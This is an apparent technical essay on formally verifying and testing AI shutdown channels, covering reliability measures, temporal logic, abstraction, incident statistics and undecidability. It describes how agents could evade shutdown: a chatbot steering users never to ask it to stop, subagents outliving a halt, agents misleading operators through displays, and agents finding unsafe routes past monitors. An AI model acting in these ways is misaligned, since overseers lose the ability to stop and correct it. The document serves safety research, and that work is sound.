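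### A channel that is up 99% of the time

Suppose an agent works in 100-hour cycles. For the first 99 hours it does routine work that cannot hurt anyone, and the stop button works. In the last hour it installs its changes on live systems. It can do harm only in this hour, and the installation disconnects the button until the hour is over.

The stop channel is available 99% of the time, but the 1% when it is unavailable is also the only time danger is present. An operator who sees an installation going wrong always presses the button when it does nothing, so success on demand, the share of dangerous occasions on which the stop works, is zero.

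AG EF stopped is still true, because the installation always ends and the button becomes available again. The operator can also enforce a stop from every reachable state, since the agent cannot extend the hour-long installation. Only the conditional formula is false, because the harm occurs before the button is available again. The table compares this channel with two others and assumes that a working button halts the agent within seconds.

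| When the channel is down | Availability | Success on demand | AG EF stopped | Conditional formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| only in the dangerous hour | 99% | 0% | true | false |
| in every hour except the dangerous one | 1% | 100% | true | true |
| in 1% of hours, at random | 99% | 99% | true | false |

The conditional formula is false for the third channel because a single outage at the wrong time violates it. If outages are random, the modeller needs a probabilistic version that requires, say, a 99% chance of a halt before harm.

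High availability sets a lower bound on how often the channel works when it is needed. If the channel is down for a fraction u of the time and danger is present for a fraction d, the channel works for at least 1 − u/d of the dangerous time. For a given availability, this bound falls as danger becomes rarer. A channel with 99.9% availability works for at least 90% of the dangerous time if danger is present 1% of the time, but it may fail on every dangerous occasion if danger is present only 0.1% of the time.

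### Probability of failure on demand

Engineers in the process industries, such as chemicals and oil refining, use the complementary measure, the probability of failure on demand. IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, uses it to define four safety integrity levels for safety functions that a plant seldom needs. The lowest level allows an average probability of failure between 1% and 10%, and the highest requires less than 0.01%.

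*Probability of Failure of Safety-Critical Systems Subject to Partial Tests* (2010) explains that, for a function the plant needs no more than once a year, this average equals the share of time the function is unavailable. By that calculation, the channel that is down in every dangerous hour has a 1% probability of failure, which is within the lowest level, even though it fails every time it is needed. The average is a good substitute only if dangers arise independently of outages. That is plausible for a valve that slowly corrodes, but much less so for an AI agent, because a single action, such as installing an update, can both create the danger and disconnect the button.

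A valve can also seize without anyone noticing. Engineers therefore operate such equipment on a schedule and repair any faults they find, which is called proof testing. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) explains in *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* that the longer a system goes without a test, the more likely it is to have a hidden fault that would stop it from working.

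If hidden faults arise at a rate of λ per year and a perfect test takes place every T years, the average probability of failure on demand is about λT/2 when λT is small. With one fault every ten years on average, this is about 5% for yearly tests and 0.4% for monthly tests. If the test misses a fifth of the faults, and these stay hidden until a complete overhaul every ten years, the average rises to about 13% with yearly tests and about 10% with monthly tests. A monthly shutdown drill has the same weakness if it kills an agent's main process but does not check whether the jobs the agent delegated have also stopped. Holding the drill more often would not help much.

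### Knowing that a stop is needed

An operator who can enforce a stop may still not know when one is needed. To express this, let K p be true in a state if p is true in every reachable state that looks the same to the operator. If a display shows a green light in one harmless state and one dangerous state, K danger is false in both. It is also false if an alarm rings in both, so the condition catches alarms that are always on as well as alarms that never sound. A requirement that the operator learn of every danger within 3 minutes is

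AG(onset → AF≤3 (K danger ∨ ¬danger))

The second alternative covers dangers that pass by themselves. The variable that exposes the problem is the display.

This condition can be stricter than necessary. An operator who presses the stop button whenever the display is ambiguous will stop the agent in time without knowing there was a danger. This policy is reasonable when a halt causes little disruption, but it is expensive if each halt stops a factory.

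The operator also needs to know whether the channel itself works. *Modelling common cause failures of large digital I&C systems with coloured Petri nets* (2014), a study of a nuclear power plant's protection system, calculates two probabilities of failure from 10,000 simulated ten-year histories. The real probability is based on all the time the system is unavailable, including time with undetected faults, while the visible probability is based only on the time after a fault is detected. The difference between them measures how far the plant's actual state departs from what the operators see.

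The danger from an AI agent may not become visible at any single moment. Perez describes an assistant that drifts beyond its task through a series of steps that each look sensible. He cites a study in which a simple monitor caught 94.7% of such violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened. Whether that leaves enough time to stop the agent depends on how long each step takes. If the agent acts every two seconds, the operator has about seven seconds.

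### Pressing the button

The escalator accident near Boston is the clearest case of a working stop button going unused. Shortly before five in the morning, the man fell at the bottom of the escalator, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Two riders pulled at him briefly and moved on. No one who passed reached for the button before a transit employee stopped the escalator.

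The case also shows that a stop's measured reliability depends on what counts as a demand. The button worked the only time someone pressed it that morning, so counting demands from the press records no failure, while counting them from the moment a person was in danger does. Demands on an AI agent's stop should also be counted from the start of the danger, because otherwise the statistics will leave out every time the agent needed to be stopped and nobody tried.

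After the accident, the transit authority ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons. In July 2026, the same escalator trapped a second rider, and this time someone stopped it within about two minutes. Two accidents cannot prove that the campaign worked, but they show how much the outcome can vary with the people present. Washington's transit authority, by contrast, had once avoided publicising its escalator buttons for fear that pranksters would press them and injure riders. It ordered prominent signs only after an escalator strangled a rider whose clothing had caught in it.

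Training and a clear rule are not enough to make people use a stop when they should. Pilots are supposed to abandon a landing when the approach is unstable, but according to a Flight Safety Foundation study that Perez cites, they do so only about 3% of the time. If the people operating an AI system pressed the stop button as rarely, a button that worked 99.9% of the time would stop the system in only about 3% of the cases where it was needed, and a more reliable button would not noticeably help.

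The modality ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩ refers to what the human could do, so it hides the possibility that the human won't act. To expose that possibility, the model needs a variable for the human's decision and a step in which the human sees the danger and does nothing. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) likewise criticises "treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control".

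### Authority

Sometimes the person with authority to stop the system does not see the danger, but someone else does. A model with a single operator cannot represent this. The model needs separate variables for who knows about the danger and who has authority to stop the system, along with the steps by which a warning passes between them. The knowledge condition then has to hold for the person with authority.

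Refineries offer a precedent. After a 2012 fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, the state required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to let the qualified operator in charge of the unit order one. There is still a delay between seeing a problem and stopping the unit, but only one conversation has to happen in between. By contrast, a federal inspector who finds an imminent danger in a workplace cannot close it. The Secretary of Labor has to ask a court for an order, which can take days. If a timed model gives an outside body the authority to stop an agent, it should include that kind of delay as well as the minutes that an update takes.

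### Partial halts and misled operators

*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) treats shutdown formally and distinguishes several of these failures. Its example is a chatbot trained to keep people talking. The chatbot can avoid shutdown by steering the conversation so that the user never asks it to stop, or by opening a new chat window when the user does ask.

In the model, H = 0 means that the human asks for a shutdown, and S = 0 means that the agent and all its subagents have shut down. The agent's decision to obey is a separate variable, so an agent may decide to obey and still not count as shut down if subagents it created earlier keep running. A test of a stop channel can detect this kind of partial halt by checking the list of copies and delegated jobs that the definition of a safe halt already requires.

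Carey and Everitt call an agent *shutdown instructable* if it meets three conditions:

- **Obedience:** if the human asks for a shutdown, the agent and its subagents shut down with probability one.
- **Vigilance:** the agent's behaviour leaves the human asking for a shutdown whenever, on the information available to the human, continuing is worse on average than stopping.
- **Caution:** stopping the agent never leaves people worse off, on average, than a chosen neutral level.

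Obedience can be written as P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1, where H = 0 means that the human requests shutdown and S = 0 means that the system shuts down. The term do(H = 0) means that the request is imposed by intervention, even in situations where this human would not have made it. A surprise drill does the same in a physical test. Without the intervention, an agent that persuades its user never to ask for shutdown would count as obedient, just as AG(request → AF stopped) is true of a system that never receives a request.

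They prove that any agent that meets all three conditions is beneficial, meaning that its expected value to the human is at least neutral. When continuing is worse than stopping, a vigilant human asks for a shutdown and an obedient agent shuts down. In all other cases, continuing is at least as good as stopping. So the agent does at least as well overall as if it always shut down, and under the third condition, always shutting down is at least neutral.

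Vigilance also covers the case of a misled operator. Suppose an agent displays "all well" in ten equally likely situations. Letting it continue is worth +1 in nine of them and −20 in the tenth, and shutting it down is worth 0. Continuing is then worth (9 − 20)/10 = −1.1 on average, so a vigilant human would press the shutdown button whenever the display shows "all well". A human who trusts the display is not vigilant, so the agent fails the definition even if it obeys every command.

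But the definition uses averages. If the bad situation is worth only −5, continuing is worth +0.4 on average, and the agent can pass while misleading the operator in one case out of ten. The conditional formula is stricter because it covers every danger in the model, but it assumes that the operator presses at the right time. The modeller can combine the two approaches by adding a step for each way the agent can change the display, then checking the knowledge condition.

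Perez reports that in exercises where models tried to undermine human oversight, the models succeeded as much because the evaluators had become inattentive and trusting as because of any skill on the models' part.

### What stopped AI systems in recorded incidents

The largest body of evidence on how often any of this goes wrong is Perez's study of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near harms. He used 80 of the 1,480 incidents recorded by May 2026 to develop his questions, then had two language models from rival companies independently classify the other 1,400. He resolved their disagreements by rules he had fixed in advance, judged the hard cases himself, and excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm.

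Nothing stopped the system in 972 (about 80%) of the remaining 1,213 incidents. Withdrawing a system after the harm was complete did not count as a stop. For example, a security robot in a Californian shopping mall hit a small child and then resumed its patrol. Perez counts this as an incident without a stop, even though the mall took its robots out of service within days.

In the other 241 incidents, the most common stop was a private decision, such as a company withdrawing its product (76 cases). Government agencies ordered 58 stops and courts 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut off 34 systems. A technical cutoff inside the system, the nearest thing to a kill switch, accounted for only 32.

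Perez also asked whether a stop had been possible in the incidents where nobody used one. In 340 of them, a stop was available. People did use a stop in about 240 other incidents, which is about 41% of the incidents where one was available. In the remaining 632 incidents where nobody used a stop, one was possible in principle but did not exist, and Perez recorded whether legal authority or technology was missing.

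| Incidents | Legal authority missing | Technology missing | Share legal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal harm | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational harm | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| Systems that do not act by themselves | 467 | 71 | 87% |
| Systems that assist a human decision | 34 | 25 | 58% |
| Autonomous systems | 5 | 30 | 14% |

The upper four rows and the lower three classify the same incidents in two different ways. Missing authority was the main gap overall, but in incidents involving physical harm or autonomous systems, the usual gap was a missing means of stopping the system. Only 6 of the 30 technical gaps for autonomous systems involved software agents, and most of the rest involved vehicles and robots, so the last row is weak evidence about the software agents that offices are now adopting.

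These figures are not probabilities of failure on demand, because the database collects things that went wrong and will seldom include a stop that prevented harm. The true rate of successful stops could therefore be much higher than 20%, or 41% where a stop was available.

The classification is uncertain too. The two models agreed in about 80% of incidents on what had stopped the system, but in only about 60% on whether a stop had been feasible. Perez resolved their disagreements, then re-examined 24 difficult incidents on which they had agreed and changed the classification of 5. He also classified deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps by convention, which accounts for part of the high legal share in the first three rows. The contrast between physical and other harms is large enough to hold despite considerable error, but the exact percentages are not reliable.

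### Whether the agent obeys

Perez found resistance to being stopped in only two of the 1,213 incidents, but some models have interfered with their own shutdown in tests. A modeller therefore cannot assume that the agent will halt when told to, and has to look for measurements of whether it does.

*Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2026) introduces KILLBENCH, a benchmark for one difficult version of the problem, in which an AI agent is using websites to carry out a harmful task. The defender has no access to the agent or the company that runs it, and can only place a signal in a web page and hope that the agent reads it and stops. The benchmark has 550 harmful requests in eight categories, from collecting personal data to harassment. The paper tests four kinds of signal, including a legal notice, a direct order to stop, and a text called AutoGuard that a search algorithm selected.

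The benchmark puts the signal on the second page of every run, so that every agent that has not already refused the task will see it. It therefore measures only whether the agent complies. A run succeeds if the agent halts when it first sees the signal, before any harmful action. The table gives the share of successes among runs in which the agent had not already refused. The averages cover all four signals and every version of the agent tested.

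| Model | Finished the task with no signal | Average halt rate | Best halt rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 37.8% | 46.2% | 96.6% |
| Grok-4.3 | 92.7% | 42.4% | 98.1% |
| Qwen3.6 | 60.5% | 25.7% | 75.5% |
| Qwen3.5 with its safety training removed | not reported | 19.0% | 39.5% |
| Gemma4 | 99.5% | 8.9% | 25.7% |

A defender cannot count on the best result, which would nearly solve the problem, because the defender does not know which model the attacker uses or how the attacker has set it up. When the agent's own instructions were to ignore stop signals, AutoGuard's average fell from 56.8% to 16.4%. In practice, some agents would also never visit the page with the signal. If half of them missed it, an average of 46% would fall to 23%.

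The signals also stop harmless agents. On 250 legitimate tasks, an agent based on GPT-5.2 succeeded 78.7% of the time without a signal, 22% with AutoGuard, and less than 2% with either the direct order or the legal notice. A website owner could reduce this disruption by placing signals only on sensitive pages, such as those for payments.

Lee and colleagues ran each combination once and measured whether agents halted, not whether harm occurred. They also tested only signals that the agent has to read, the weakest kind of stop. A company that runs its own agent can instead revoke the agent's credentials. The results are a reason to keep the step from PENDING back to PENDING in a model of a stop channel wherever the halt depends on the agent's response to a message.

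### Whether the overseer chooses the right moment

An overseer who is watching and willing to act can still act at the wrong time. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested this with AI models as overseers. They watched agents issue refunds, cancel orders and correct stock records in the simulated back office of an online shop. Before each irreversible action, the overseer saw the run so far and the action about to happen. It could let the action proceed or replace it with another, but it could replace only one action per run, and nobody told it whether the run would fail.

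To score an intervention, Canale and Soulis restored the simulation to the moment before the action, carried out the replacement, and let the same agent continue, repeating this five times. They then did the same with the agent's original action and subtracted its success rate from the replacement's, so an overseer got no credit for runs that would have recovered anyway. The test used 62 runs that were heading for failure and 25 that were heading for success. The net score covers all 87 runs and deducts 5 points for each intervention.

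| Overseer | Intervened in failing runs | Gain in failing runs (points) | Intervened in good runs | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59 of 62 | 45.5 | 2 of 25 | 29.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62 of 62 | 43.5 | 3 of 25 | 27.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61 of 62 | 35.5 | 1 of 25 | 21.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 62 of 62 | 32.9 | 8 of 25 | 19.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62 of 62 | 30.6 | 3 of 25 | 18.1 |

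The overseers intervened in nearly every failing run and seldom in good ones, yet even the best raised the success rate in failing runs by less than half. Their main difficulty was choosing when to intervene and what to do. GPT-6.1 Sol is the clearest example. When it was given the whole of a failed run and told that the run had failed, its corrections gained 45.2 points, 14.5 more than when it monitored runs live. In live runs it tended to use its one intervention early, usually to make the agent look something up, so it could not intervene when the agent made its mistake later.

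A company choosing an overseer should therefore test it on live runs and not rely on how well it explains past failures. The evidence is limited, however, because the experiment used one simulated office and 41 of the 62 failing runs came from a single agent. The agents made honest mistakes and did not try to hide them. Repairing a run is also harder than stopping it. An overseer that halts the agent before its first wrong refund prevents the harm, even if it cannot determine the right refund. A fairer test of a stop channel would let the overseer halt the run and would count the irreversible mistakes made before the halt.

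### Where the logic ends

Modelling each failure in this section adds a variable, and each variable brings a new assumption. If the model contains the proposition "the halt works", a sceptical engineer can replace it with a more detailed account, in which the halt revokes the agent's credentials and every service then rejects them. That account assumes that every service rejects revoked credentials. The engineer can model the services too, but must then assume something about how quickly they receive the list of revoked credentials. Wherever the engineer stops, the model checker takes the last assumption as given and works out what follows from it, so only a test of the real equipment can support that assumption.

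Such tests also have limits. HSE points out that engineers cannot test some components, such as canisters of explosion-suppressing powder, without destroying them. Others cannot be tested in the usual way while the plant is running, or testing them would expose workers to new hazards. Some tests miss some kinds of fault. An AI company faces similar obstacles. A full shutdown drill interrupts service to its customers, and a drill on a spare copy of the system does not test the permissions and connections of the live one.

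The number of tests also matters. If the stop worked only 99% of the time, the probability of 299 successful presses in a row would be just under 5%. So a company needs about 300 successes without a failure to claim 99% reliability with the usual 95% confidence, and about 3,000 to claim 99.9%. These figures assume that the tests resemble real demands. For the agent that disconnects its button one hour in every hundred, 300 successful presses during routine work would be no evidence that the button works during the hour of installation.

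## Carrying the result from the model to the real system

A real deployment has too many states to list. Ten agents like the one in the running example, with six states each, have about 60 million combined states, and twenty have more than 10^15. Modellers therefore merge states that look alike and check the smaller model. Whether the result carries over to the real system depends on the kind of claim being checked.

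The usual way to merge states produces an over-approximation. The merged state gets every step that any of its members has, so the model contains all the real behaviour and often some extra. The extra behaviour does not undermine claims about all paths, because if no path in the model leads to an accident, no real path does either. But a claim that some path exists may be true in the model only because merging created that path. Godefroid therefore describes ordinary abstraction as limited to universal properties, which are claims about all paths.

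AG EF stopped combines both kinds of claim because it requires every reachable state to have some path to a halt. Leaving doubtful steps out of the model instead of adding them doesn't help. Every path to a halt in the smaller model is real, but the model may omit a step that leads to a state from which no halt can be reached.

### A merged state that hides a trap

Suppose a modeller merges two states of the original running example, WORK and DETACHED, into one state, BUSY. This is an easy mistake because the job is running in both states and *stopped* is false in both, so they look the same unless the model records which machine the job is on. BUSY keeps WORK's steps to RUN and UPDATE. It also has a step to itself, because WORK leads to DETACHED and DETACHED leads to itself.

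The backward search now finds STOPPED, then PENDING, then RUN, and then BUSY and UPDATE. These are all the states in the merged model, so AG EF stopped is true there, although it is false in the original. The checker relies on the path BUSY, RUN, PENDING, STOPPED, whose first step is possible from WORK but not from DETACHED.

An over-approximation can also make the formula fail when the real system satisfies it. Suppose the agent needs administrator rights to move the job and can never get them. If the model leaves out this requirement, the agent in the model can move the job, and the checker reports a trap that the real system cannot reach.

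### May steps and must steps

The remedy is to record two kinds of step between merged states. There is a may step from A to B if at least one real state in A has a step into B, and a must step if every real state in A has one. Every must step is therefore also a may step. Larsen and Thomsen introduced models of this kind, called modal transition systems, in 1988.

The checker can now give three answers. AG EF stopped is

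- **true** if must steps lead to a halt from every state that may steps can reach;
- **false** if must steps lead to a state from which even may steps cannot reach a halt;
- **unknown** in all other cases.

The table applies the definitions to BUSY.

| Step from BUSY | Does WORK have it? | Does DETACHED have it? | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| to RUN | yes | no | may |
| to UPDATE | yes | no | may |
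| to BUSY | yes, by moving the job | yes, by continuing it | must |

All steps from the other states are must steps, because each of those states stands for a single real state. The only must step from BUSY leads back to BUSY, so must steps never reach STOPPED from there, and the answer is no longer "true". It isn't "false" either, because may steps lead to STOPPED from every state. The checker therefore reports "unknown", and BUSY is the state to examine. If the modeller splits BUSY according to whether the stop channel reaches the job, WORK and DETACHED reappear and the answer becomes "false".

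Godefroid shows that every "true" or "false" obtained this way also holds in the real system, provided the modeller has built the may and must steps correctly. This applies to all CTL formulas, including those that mix claims about all paths with claims about some path. The method takes little extra computation, since a three-valued check amounts to two ordinary ones.

The drawback is that the answer may be "unknown" even when the real system satisfies the property. Suppose the developers prevent the agent from moving the job, but the modeller keeps DETACHED in the model, merged with WORK into BUSY. The real system can no longer reach DETACHED, but BUSY still has no must step to RUN because the definition of a must step also counts unreachable states. The modeller has to remove DETACHED or split BUSY to get a definite answer.

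The same idea works for checking whether the operator can enforce a stop. The model should include every step the agent may be able to take, but only operator steps that are certain to be available. If the check passes on this model, the operator can also enforce a stop in the real system. A failed check may not carry over because, as Godefroid notes, existing methods for simplifying two-player games preserve a winning plan for only one player. If it is unclear who controls a step, the cautious choice is to assign it to the agent.

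### Equivalent models and refined designs

Some merges preserve the truth of every CTL formula because the merged model is bisimilar to the original. Two models are bisimilar if their states can be matched so that the initial states match, matched states have the same labels, and every step from one of two matched states has a counterpart from the other, leading to matched states again.

WORK and UPDATE have the same next states, RUN and UPDATE, in the version without DETACHED. Merging WORK and UPDATE therefore gives a bisimilar model, and AG EF stopped keeps its value. If the specification also uses the label *connected*, which is false in UPDATE and true in WORK, the modeller must keep the two states separate.

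Engineers also work in the other direction, turning a general design into a specific program that makes some of the choices the design left open. Any claim that holds on all paths of the design also holds for the program, but a path that the design allowed may no longer exist, just as the policy of never leaving PENDING removed every path to a halt after a press.

May and must steps solve this problem as well. If the design marks the step from PENDING to STOPPED as a must step, a valid program has to keep it. When AG EF stopped is "true" for such a design, it is true for every program that keeps all the must steps and adds no steps beyond the may steps.

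### Caution about harm and caution about human options

The over-approximation that Dalrymple and colleagues recommend for guaranteed safe AI helps avoid underestimating harm, but it can overstate what humans are able to do. Suppose nobody knows whether a cloud provider would act on a request to revoke an agent's access at night. An over-approximation includes both outcomes, so the model can satisfy an EF property through the outcome in which the provider acts, even if the real provider would not. A world model for shutdown should therefore include every option the agent might have, but only those operator options that are known to work.

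The debate about world models has mostly concerned harm. Critics doubt that anyone can build a sound over-approximation of something like human psychology that is precise enough to prove anything useful. Defenders reply that a model can be correct without being exact. For example, it may establish that a temperature stays below 50 degrees without predicting the temperature. This is a good answer for many claims about harm, but it helps less with shutdown, because a model that leaves open whether the stop command arrives cannot establish that the operator can stop the agent.

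*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* acknowledges that sound abstractions of physical laws "remain challenging to construct". A stop channel should be easier to model than physics or psychology, because engineers design most of it and can simplify the parts they cannot model.

Language models can write world models quickly, but the results are often wrong. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) reports that 134 of 135 generated models of games passed a mechanical audit, but only 28 exactly matched the reference model. The game models tended to contain structure that the game did not have, while models of open-ended situations more often lacked expected structure. In a model of a stop channel, an invented step can add a path to a halt that the real system lacks, and a missing step can hide a trap, a state from which the system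 can no longer be stopped. The next stage of the research is to compare models by bisimulation instead of to a fixed depth. This would suit checking AG EF stopped, because a trap can lie beyond any fixed depth.

*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) tested two language models on 303 logic problems and found that they can produce valid proofs from unfaithful translations of the problem. The paper identifies this as a potential gap in guaranteed safe AI, because a proof checker can confirm the proof but not the translation.

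A world model that predicts well may still be wrong about shutdown. Yu (2026) reviews 163 works in *Towards Safe World Models* and concludes that predictive accuracy alone does not establish safety. If operators press the stop button once in 10,000 steps, a model can be wrong about every press and still predict 99.99% of steps correctly.

*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) is more optimistic and cites research in which agents learn world models with a measurable error. A bound on that error could help identify must steps. If a step has a probability of 5% in the model and the error is at most 2 percentage points, its true probability is at least 3%, so the step certainly exists. But if a step into a trap has a probability of zero in the model, its true probability may still be as high as 2%. The error bound is therefore enough to confirm that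 a path to a halt exists, but not to rule out a trap.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

The largest practical test of these ideas is a £59 million programme at ARIA, a British government research agency. Dalrymple launched it to demonstrate AI systems with mathematical safety guarantees, and it has since changed course twice. In November 2025, ARIA (2025) said it had cancelled a planned phase of machine-learning research because Dalrymple expected many of the capabilities the programme needed to arrive soon without it.

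The second change came in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis, Nora Ammann explains that the original plan was partly to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through verified "gatekeepers". She now considers timely international agreement less likely. The programme has moved £18 million from machine learning to tools for modelling and proof, and its first applications are in cybersecurity. It is due to end in late 2027.

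Ammann is now the programme's director, and Dalrymple is a technical adviser. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, eight new projects will share £22 million to test whether AI can help prove that production-grade software and hardware are secure. The projects range from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android phones.

This narrower focus suits the stop requirement because the software that revokes credentials and kills processes is much easier to specify than an AI system's effects on the world. But Ammann points out that people who did not produce a proof need good reason to believe that it applies to the system in front of them. For a stop channel, the proof should at least identify the exact software version, permissions and network settings it covers.

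### What no general checker can decide

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) considers agents that an attacker may have rewritten. He proves that no program, however fast, can always finish and correctly decide whether a given agent in a given environment has any chance of ever violating his definition of corrigibility.

The proof uses the halting problem, the question of whether an arbitrary program P ever finishes. No program can answer this question in every case. Nayebi constructs an agent that idles until P finishes, if it ever does, and then misbehaves. Anyone who could decide whether this agent ever misbehaves could also decide whether P finishes.

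The same construction works for AG EF stopped. Suppose the agent runs P while it works and moves its job to DETACHED if P finishes, and that the operator can otherwise always cause a halt by pressing the button. AG EF stopped is then true exactly when P never finishes, so no checker can give the right answer for every such agent.

This theorem assumes arbitrary agents and unlimited time, so it does not rule out a proof about a particular agent. Nayebi lists three ways forward: restrict agents to a class that a checker can handle, accept statistical guarantees, or rely on layers of incentives, detection and response. He doubts that people will restrict agents and pursues the other two. He argues that a verifier that examines only a limited number of steps can decide safety in randomised polynomial time, meaning reasonably quickly and with a small chance of error. But he defines safety as zero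 probability of misbehaviour, and sampled runs cannot distinguish zero from one in a billion. Passing an audit based on samples would therefore be weak evidence that an agent is not waiting for a rare trigger to misbehave.

Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, study an agent, a language model that can run programs on a computer. They ask whether the agent will ever run a program that behaves like a given dangerous one. No algorithm can decide this for all agents and inputs if the agent's tools may run forever. The same is true if the agent's context, its record of the input and tool results, can grow without limit, or if the numbers in it can.

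With limits on all three, the agent must eventually halt or repeat an earlier context, so a checker can simulate it until then. The checker also needs a way to recognise a dangerous request, which is impossible in general if "dangerous" depends on everything a program would do. Even with such a test, the problem is PSPACE-complete when the checker has the agent's full description, so every known method can take exponential time in the worst case.

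A verifier that can only query the agent may have to examine every possible context. If a context holds ten entries and each is a digit from 0 to 9, there are more than ten billion contexts. A real language model's context is vastly larger.

### Checking a controller around the agent

These results concern predicting what an agent will do, but a stop channel can be designed so that nobody has to predict it. Suppose a small controller outside the agent refuses every request to move the job, ends updates after a fixed time and kills the job when the operator presses the button. The model can then let the agent request anything at any moment. The controller refuses the move whether or not P finishes, so the checker has to examine only the controller's states, perhaps a few hundred.

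*Containment Verification* (2026) takes this approach and proves properties of the framework through which an agent acts. The proofs cover only what the framework represents, such as the type of each action, its arguments and the state of the system. A stop requirement in this format can refer to processes, credentials and connections, but not to the agent's intentions.

Franco and Gershenson show that a list of approved tools offers little protection if it includes an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, because the agent can pass a forbidden program to the interpreter as data. For a stop channel, it is therefore safer for the controller to restrict which machines, accounts and networks a process can reach than which programs it can run.

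*Containment Verification* also describes two gaps. The proof applies to a mathematical state machine and not to the running Python code, and the state machine leaves out concurrency, timing, side channels and hardware. Leaving out concurrency is a serious problem for shutdown, because an agent might start a new copy just as the controller lists the copies to kill.

The other gap is that a condition can pass without checking anything. In one experiment, a safety condition referred to a field that was empty in every reachable state, so the condition was always true. The verifier accepted it, and the running system's safety surface went unmonitored. Testing the condition on deliberately broken models can expose this kind of mistake.

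### Watching a live run

If a team cannot verify a system in advance and monitors it instead, a log of one run can neither confirm nor refute AG EF stopped. The log contains only the steps the system took, not those it could have taken. The table gives three logs and, for each, two versions of the running example that could have produced it.

| Log | A version where AG EF stopped is true | A version where it is false |
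|---|---|---|
| RUN, WORK, RUN, WORK, … | without DETACHED | the original |
| RUN, PENDING, STOPPED, … | without DETACHED | the original |
| RUN, WORK, DETACHED, DETACHED, … | the original plus a step from DETACHED to PENDING | the original |

A successful halt proves only that the system could be halted from the states that run passed through before it stopped. Even if a job has been impossible to stop for a month, the log can't prove it, because the log doesn't rule out a way to stop the job that nobody used.

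A monitor becomes useful once it has a model. The checker can compute in advance the set of states from which the operator can enforce a stop. While the system runs, the monitor determines which model state the system is in and blocks any action that could lead outside that set. It has to block the action before the system takes it, because an alarm raised in DETACHED comes too late.

Dantas and colleagues found that runtime monitoring is the most mature way to enforce safety rules on language-model agents, but that its guarantees cover only single steps or short periods. Computing a set of safe states in advance partly overcomes this limit, because the monitor can then keep the system inside the set by checking one step at a time. But it must block every way out of the set. In one study they review, a safeguard stopped 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer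 than 5% of tasks safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues caution that this finding needs replication.

The monitor can also test the model. If the system takes a step that is not in the model, the model is not an over-approximation, and any proof based on it is void until someone adds the step and repeats the check. Ammann's programme includes monitoring of this kind, which compares incoming observations with the mathematical model and reports anomalies that may affect safety. Because the monitor observes only what the system does, it cannot detect that a stop button is broken if nobody presses it.

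### Rechecking and stop drills

A proof about a stop channel can go out of date within days because developers keep changing what an agent can do. Only new abilities can break a claim that nothing bad happens, since removing a step cannot create a path to harm. But removing a step can also break AG EF stopped. For example, a security team might close a network port that seems unused, not knowing that it carries the stop command.

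| Change | Effect on the model | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| the agent gains a tool or permission | new agent steps | check whether it can now reach a trap |
| someone removes a permission or network connection | fewer steps, perhaps on the path to a halt | check that a stop is still enforceable from every reachable state |
| the agent gains an interpreter | every action its permissions allow becomes possible | add all these actions and check again |
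| a new copy or another agent joins | new combined states | check the whole group together |
| a cloud provider changes its service | a must step may become a may step | run a drill, update the model and check again |

Checking a new agent by itself is not enough, because agents that are each safe alone can be unsafe together. Franco and Gershenson prove this with two simple agents. One only sends a number, and the other runs a dangerous program only if it receives that number. Sub-agents raise the same problem, so Nayebi requires every sub-agent to respect shutdown commands as its parent does. A controller can support this by launching all copies itself and connecting each one to the stop channel before that copy starts work.

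If the model is small, developers can automate the check and block any change to permissions until the check passes. To protect against unreported changes, they can also give each approval an expiry date, after which the agent moves to a safe halt unless someone has repeated the check.

Stop drills test the assumptions behind the checker's result. The must steps on the path to a halt are a natural list of what to test. In the fully repaired running example, a drill should confirm that an update ends on time, that the operator can then press the button, and that the press halts every process. The team should start some drills during an update or a transaction, and some with many copies running, because a button that works when the agent is idle may fail in those states. It should also hold a drill after any change to the stop channel, without waiting for the next scheduled date.

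A successful drill supports a must step only under the drill's conditions, but a single failure refutes it. If a press fails to halt the agent, the modeller has to change the PENDING-to-STOPPED step from must to may and add the possibility of waiting in PENDING. The checker's result for AG EF stopped then changes from "true" to "unknown" and stays "unknown" until the developers find and repair the fault.
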